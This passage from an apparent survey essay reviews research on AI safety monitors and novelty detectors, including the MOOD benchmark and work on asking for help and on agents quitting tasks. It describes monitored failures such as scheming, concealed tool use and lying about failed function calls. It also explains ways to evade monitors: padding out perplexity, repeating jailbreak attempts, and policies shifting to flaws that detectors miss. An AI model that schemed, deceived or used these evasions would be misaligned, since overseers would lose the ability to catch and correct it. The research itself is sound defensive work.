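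Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the problem by training their own monitors on deliberately restricted data. The main training set of their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), has 85,164 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from an existing dataset. One language model wrote answers with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful the answers actually were.

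The training set excludes seven kinds of failure, which appear only in the tests. Four involve unusual prompts, and the other three (scheming, sycophancy and controlling behavior) pair familiar prompts with unusual answers. Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the training set for the excluded failures. It usually reported them in fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those reports were mistaken.

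Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of 2,160 ordinary safe conversations, or about 22. The table shows recall at that threshold for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Guard model | Ensemble of five guard models | Guard model with two novelty detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request phrased to get past its safety training | 46.3% | 48.4% | 70.0% |
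| Missing tools | Pretends that a nonexistent function exists or that a failed call worked | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Conceals a harmful action, such as sending private data to outsiders | 2.8% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Reasons that it may be under test and plans for a harmful outcome later | 37.1% | 28.8% | 51.4% |
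| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters users and reinforces their beliefs, true or not | 49.9% | 48.2% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Subtly tries to control what the user does | 82.7% | 80.4% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | | 31.3% | 29.5% | 39.2% |
| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | | 38.8% | 37.1% | 45.7% |

The averages Feng and colleagues report (38.8%, 37.1% and 45.7%) include the familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. On the held-out failures alone, every monitor does worse, but adding novelty detectors helps slightly more, by about 8 percentage points instead of 7.

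One of the two detectors is the perplexity of the conversation under a language model fine-tuned on safe training conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations from those on safe training conversations. The monitor adds them to the guard model's score:

combined score = guard score + λ · novelty score

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This let them set λ without using the held-out failures, as a developer facing unknown failures would have to.

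The size of the benefit depends on the threshold. Adding only Mahalanobis distance to the guard model raised average recall over all eight test sets from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false positive rate, but only from 33.7% to 34.9% at a 0.5% rate.

Feng and colleagues also had a general instruction-following model rate how well each conversation fit a set of written principles. These ratings had an average recall of 18.2%. The model occasionally gave very low ratings to safe conversations, so the threshold had to be very strict to keep false alarms at 1%. Adding the same model's rating of its own certainty to the guard model was more useful, and raised average recall to 41.2%.

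### Why the ensemble added nothing

The ensemble uses the highest score from its five guard models, in the hope that at least one will give an unfamiliar failure a high score. But the models' scores were highly correlated, so the ensemble behaved much like a single guard model. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of safe conversations, which forces the threshold up. If the models' scores don't differ in ways that make up for this, recall can fall, as it did for scheming.

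The ensemble's members all started from the same pretrained model, as in Gleave and Irving's ensemble of reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues got better results by varying the pretraining, but that would be expensive for large guard models. With Qwen2.5 7B as the base, the ensemble scored 33.5%, slightly better than a single guard model's 32.0%.

### Short anomalies in long conversations

Perplexity helped with sycophancy but not with deceptive function calls. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the number of unusual tokens (words or parts of words). Flattery runs through a whole answer, whereas a deceptive function call may involve only a few unusual tokens. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments, yet few tokens in that conversation had high perplexity.

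Perplexity can hide a few very surprising tokens because it averages over all the tokens. It is usually the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Suppose a conversation has 300 tokens and the average is normally 2, for a perplexity of 7.4. If five tokens are very surprising, with −log p = 8, the average rises to 2.1 and the perplexity to 8.2. If 100 tokens are only mildly surprising, with −log p = 3, the average rises to 2.33 and the perplexity to 10.3. Ordinary differences between conversations could easily hide the smaller rise.

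Averaging also weakened the activation-based detector. When Feng and colleagues averaged the guard model's activations over all tokens, Mahalanobis distance gave an average recall of 39.3%, barely above the 38.8% that the guard model achieved alone. Using only the activations at the last token gave 44.8%. The guard model makes its judgment from the last token, where its activations can incorporate information from the whole conversation.

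### Deceptive function calls and insecure code

No method reached 20% recall on either kind of deceptive function call or on insecure code, with any of the six base models. The best result on insecure code was 3.7%.

Little in the guard model's training would lead it to flag these conversations. Function calls in the training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so a guard model can learn that function calls are harmless and then label a conversation safe even when a call fails and the assistant lies about it. Insecure code differs even more from the harmful answers in the training set, and spotting the problem requires understanding the code.

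A novelty detector should be able to help, since the situation is new even if the guard model classifies it as safe. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B to find out why Mahalanobis distance helped more with some failures and perplexity more with others. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line running from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling answers lay near the same line, so they didn't look very new. Function calls and insecure code lay farther away, and the distance detector produced its largest relative improvements on them. But recall had started near zero, and for insecure code it rose only from 0% to 3.2%.

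Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's internal representations can discard distinctions that don't matter in its training data, which is close to what Trinh and colleagues concluded about the coin. If a guard model is trained without examples of deceptive function calls, nothing in its training requires it to represent whether an assistant's report matches what the function returned. Its activations may therefore lack the information a detector would need.

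### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure how often novelty detectors flag unfamiliar but harmless conversations, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
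| Guard model with both | 97.8% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

The monitor that flagged 98.4% of the harmless Swahili conversations flagged only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. A change of language moves the activations much farther than a security flaw does, although only the flaw is harmful.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data removed most of the false alarms and left average recall at 44.8%. The formula for Mahalanobis distance helps explain how so few examples could have such a large effect on a detector fitted to tens of thousands of conversations. Suppose a detector has 10,000 training examples with variance 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the average along it. Their squared distance is 100²/1 = 10,000. Adding 20 Swahili examples raises the variance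 to about 21, because each is so far from the average, and the squared distance drops to about 480.

The same calculation suggests that the detector becomes more tolerant of everything in that direction, including harmful conversations in Swahili. MOOD has no unsafe Swahili conversations, so the stable recall figure shows only that the monitor still works on the original test sets. Developers would need to check that the guard model can recognize harm in Swahili before they adjust the novelty detector to accept the language.

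### Larger models and broader training data

Feng and colleagues report that a small guard model with novelty detectors can have higher recall than a much larger one without them. With Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model alone. This was not the case with Gemma 2, where the smallest guard model with both detectors reached 34.8% and the largest one alone reached 40.4%. Adding both detectors to the largest Gemma model raised its average recall only to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained this model with unsuitable settings.

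Training guard models on more kinds of failure might make novelty detectors less necessary. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a guard model for each of the seven held-out kinds of failure, adding that kind to its training data. For each kind, they counted the conversations flagged by at least one of the six models trained on a different kind, and compared this with the number flagged by a single model trained on all six. If the single model does better, the variety itself has helped it generalize.

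With Gemma 2 2B, broader training raised recall on scheming from 36% for the six separate models to 70% for the single model, and on hidden tool use from 8% to 23%. The single model did slightly or clearly worse on jailbreaks, sycophancy and missing tools, and both approaches caught almost no insecure code. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, because six monitors that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%. Even so, broader training doesn't look like a reliable substitute for detecting novelty.

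### Inputs that nobody chose to fool the detector

None of these tests used a search to find inputs that would get past the detector. Trinh and colleagues placed the coins at random, and Mittag and colleagues injected faults of fixed kinds. MOOD's jailbreaks are attempts to defeat a language model's safety training, but nobody revised them in response to these monitors' scores. The results therefore measure how well the detectors handle unfamiliar inputs, but not how well they handle inputs optimized to evade them.

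A search could exploit several of the weaknesses described above. In the perplexity example, adding 2,700 ordinary tokens to the conversation with five very surprising ones would lower its perplexity from 8.2 to less than 7.5, almost back to normal. The best monitor in the MOOD table misses 30% of jailbreaks, so someone who tried ten different ones would have a 97% chance of getting at least one past it, if the attempts were independent and the developer didn't block that person after an early alarm.

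That monitor flags about 90% of controlling answers but only 0.6% of answers with insecure code. If developers used its alarm as a penalty when training a policy, the failures it rarely flags could remain, as in the earlier example of visible and invisible flaws.

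## What a system should do when the alarm sounds

A detector doesn't prevent harm by itself. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to plan before deployment what the system will do immediately, how people will assess the alert, and how they will fix the cause. When the alarm sounds, the system can stop, switch to a simpler policy that developers trust, or ask a person. Later, developers can collect data on the new situation and retrain the system.

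Stopping helps only if the alarm comes early enough and the system can stop safely. A robot arm can usually freeze safely, but a car in the fast lane of a highway can't. Asking for help requires someone who knows the answer and can give it in time. Retraining helps only with cases that come after the one that set off the alarm.

### Enough time to stop

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) measured how often alarms come in time. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 test runs. They then made five altered versions of the task and recorded 100 runs of each. They counted a safety failure when the box fell to the floor, or more than 10 centimeters onto the table. This never happened in the unchanged task.

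To find out how much warning was needed, they replayed each run that ended in a drop. They froze the arm one step before the drop, then two steps before, and so on, until freezing prevented it. They checked whether each of three detectors had raised an alarm by that point. The first measures the distance from the current state to the nearest training states. The second predicts several future states from the sequence so far, and the third predicts the next state from the current state and action. They set each threshold to flag 1% of steps in ordinary runs. The table shows the results for the third detector, which did best on average.

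| Change to the task | Runs with a drop | Drops that freezing could prevent | Average warning needed | Drops with a timely alarm | Runs without a drop that had an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 13 steps | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 19 steps | 43% | 56% |
| Ball instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 16 steps | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 10 steps | 75% | 52% |
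| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 steps | 29% | 100% |

Freezing the arm, however early, could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops with the moving box, probably because the box kept moving and fell off the table. Preventing the other drops would have required a better fallback, even with a perfect detector. Standard scores didn't reveal this problem, since the same detector distinguished moving-box steps from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

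The best detector depended on when the change became visible. The simple distance detector gave a timely alarm for 92% of drops involving a box near the edge, where the box's position is unusual from the first step. It did so for only 10% of drops involving extra weight, which shows only once the arm starts to lift.

The alarms in the last column correctly detected novelty, because the task had changed in every one of those runs, but the change wasn't dangerous. Freezing the arm each time would have stopped runs that were going to succeed. With the box near the edge, for example, the robot still completed the task in 89 of 100 runs. Haider and colleagues also never ran the arm with a detector connected, so their figures only estimate the benefit.

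### Forty-six true alarms and ten thousand false ones

False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare and a person has to review each alarm. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has 46% recall and a 1% false positive rate, about the same as the best monitor in the tests by Feng and colleagues. A million conversations include 100 bad ones, of which the monitor flags 46. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 good ones, or about 10,000. Only about one alarm in 220 is real. At three minutes each, reviewing them all takes about 500 hours.

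The number of alarms that people can review therefore determines the threshold. If they can review only 5,000 per million conversations, the false positive rate has to be about 0.5%. One of Feng and colleagues' monitors had a recall of 35% at that rate and 56% at 2%. In this example, the stricter threshold yields 35 true alarms and 5,000 false ones, and the looser one yields 56 and 20,000. The first 35 true alarms come with about 140 false alarms each, and the next 21 with about 700 each.

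A system can use a looser alarm threshold when its response is less disruptive. Asking a user to confirm a payment takes a few seconds, so a bank could tolerate far more false alarms than if each one blocked the account.

The workload can also jump when harmless traffic changes. If 1% of the million conversations switched to Swahili, the monitor that flagged 98% of harmless Swahili conversations would produce about 9,800 extra false alarms, nearly doubling the total.

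Failures caused by an optimizer may not stay rare. If a policy in training has adopted a hack and 10% of its answers are bad, a monitor with the original recall and false positive rate flags 46,000 bad answers and 9,000 good ones per million, so five alarms in six are real. The share of flagged answers also rises from 1% to 5.5%, so developers could notice the problem from the alarm rate and read only a sample of the flagged answers. But this works only if recall stays at 46%, and training the policy against the alarm could lower it.

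### Asking a mentor less and less often

An agent that asks for help at a constant rate needs more supervisors as its use grows. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can ask a mentor for help less and less often and still avoid disaster almost as well as the mentor does.

At each of T steps, the agent receives an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids an irreparable disaster at that step, so the chance of avoiding disaster on all T steps is the product of the payoffs. The agent never observes these payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding disaster on all T steps minus its own. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

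The main assumption is that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as good for a similar input. If m(x) is the mentor's action for x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization, and they prove that it isn't enough by itself. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and the right action in each section is unrelated to the right action in any other. With L = 1, a wrong action can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding disaster is about e⁻¹¹, or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor is perfectly safe.

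They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor, and give less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate policy at random according to the weights, and see which action it proposes.
3. Take that action if the mentor has already chosen it for a nearby input. If not, ask.

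The third step is a novelty detector that checks the proposed action as well as the input. Even when the input is familiar, the system may ask a question if the mentor took a different action in similar cases.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each one can add to the risk. For inputs with n dimensions, leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, and each adds at most about T^(−2/(2n+1)) to the risk. Together they add at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)), which approaches zero as T grows. Questions become rarer because each answer covers a small region around its input, and a limited number of these regions can cover a bounded space. The regions must shrink as T grows, but slowly enough that the share of steps with a question still falls, in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)).

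That decline is very slow when inputs have many dimensions. Halving the share takes 64 times as many steps in one dimension and about 4 trillion times as many in ten. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle become self-sufficient, but it doesn't give a practical schedule for one that works from camera images.

The guarantee can hold even if an adversary chooses every input in response to the agent's past behavior, so it would cover an optimizer. But this version works only for restricted families of policies, and even the set of all rules of the form "act if x is above some cutoff" is too broad. A second version allows that set but requires the inputs to be spread out enough that no region receives more than 1/σ times its share under a uniform distribution. If a search keeps returning to a few inputs, σ is small, and the guarantee weakens because the bound on regret grows in proportion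 to 1/σ.

The distance also has to reflect whatever matters for safety, which it can't do if the features omit something important. Trinh and colleagues suspected that this happened with the coin in CoinRun.

In many tasks, an action also changes which situations come next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, so an agent that can learn only by trying them has to gamble. With a mentor and similar assumptions, the paper's algorithm earns an average reward that approaches the mentor's, while its rate of asking approaches zero. This holds even if there are infinitely many states and nobody resets the agent.

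### Abstaining when nobody can answer

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) replace the mentor with an option to do nothing. At each step, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains for a reward of zero. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. This reward changes gradually with the input and is positive at one fully familiar point. An input's novelty is its distance from that point.

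The agent has to be cautious from the start. If very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always follows the policy on its first step can have an infinite expected loss. But no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a small average loss if every input is far away. Suppose all T inputs are at distance T, where the policy might earn 1 each time or lose about L · T each time. An agent that never tries the policy could miss out on a total reward of T, but trying it once could lose about as much.

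Their algorithm handles the cases in between. It always abstains beyond a distance of ln T, which is about 14 for a million steps. Within that distance, it divides the space into small cubes and follows the policy in each until the observed rewards show that the policy is harmful there. The algorithm deliberately allows some bad outcomes, but the distance limit keeps them from being catastrophic.

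Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent's average loss relative to ideal choices approaches zero if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. An optimizer that adapts to the agent would violate that condition. Their bound on total loss is also weak for realistic run lengths. With one-dimensional inputs and a million steps, its main term is about 1.9 million before constants, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million.

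### Telling agents to quit

Language-model agents can also decide for themselves when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and smart locks. The requests were harmless but left out something important. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

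Another language model scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents they could quit raised safety by an average of 0.17. Telling them they must quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information to act safely, raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became no safer. The six proprietary models gained an average of 0.64 in safety and lost 0.10 in helpfulness.

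The small loss of helpfulness is encouraging, but the agents' average helpfulness score was only 1.0 before they received the instructions, so it couldn't have fallen much. Every scenario was also built around a risk, so the test doesn't show how often the agents would quit routine tasks, which would matter most in ordinary use.

Plaut accepts in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an agent with aims its developers didn't intend would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He replies that the method is meant for use in training, not for catching misaligned agents after deployment. Developers would train the agent to be uncertain about its objective, which would give it a reason to ask. That is a fair answer, but the method then depends on the training having worked.

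### Training on reviewed alarms

After reviewing the alarms, developers can add the real failures to the guard model's unsafe examples. They can also add the harmless cases to the training data so that they no longer count as novel, as Feng and colleagues suggest. The monitor should then catch more failures of the kinds it has flagged and raise fewer false alarms.

But in the earlier example, reviewers never see the 54 bad conversations that the monitor missed. These are mixed in with about 990,000 unflagged conversations, so people would have to read about 18,000 to find one. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends looking for near misses as well as anomalies. He gives the example of a self-driving car that keeps the required two meters from a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumps out of the way, a near miss that would not appear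 as a problem in the car's own records.

Reviewers' mistakes also enter the training data. If reviewers wrongly mark five of the 46 real failures as harmless, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance could become much less sensitive to similar failures. Under the assumptions of the earlier Swahili calculation, five mislabeled examples of one kind of failure would lower its squared distance from 10,000 to about 1,700.

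Developers can also use an optimizer to find failures on purpose. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to play Minecraft in ways that a world model predicted badly. They retrained the world model on an equal mix of these failures and ordinary recordings, rescored the failures, and used the policy to find more. The resulting model predicted better than one given the same amount of extra training on a fixed policy's games. But when the KL penalty was too weak, the policy began swinging the camera wildly. This caused large prediction errors, and training on them used up the model's capacity without making its predictions more useful.

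An optimizer that keeps running can find flaws faster than review and retraining can fix them. Suppose a reward model badly overrates 20 kinds of answers, and a detector flags nine of them. A policy takes one day to find and exploit a new kind, while review and retraining take six days. If training continues during the repair, the policy spends most of its time exploiting an unfixed flaw. Pausing the policy's training whenever the alarm rate jumps would prevent most of this exploitation.

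Pausing doesn't help with the other 11 kinds. Once developers have repaired the nine that the detector flags, the policy shifts to one that the detector misses, and the alarms stop. The developers might conclude that the repairs had worked. Flawed answers would be common by then, so reading a few dozen random answers could reveal the problem, but only if the readers can recognize the flaw.
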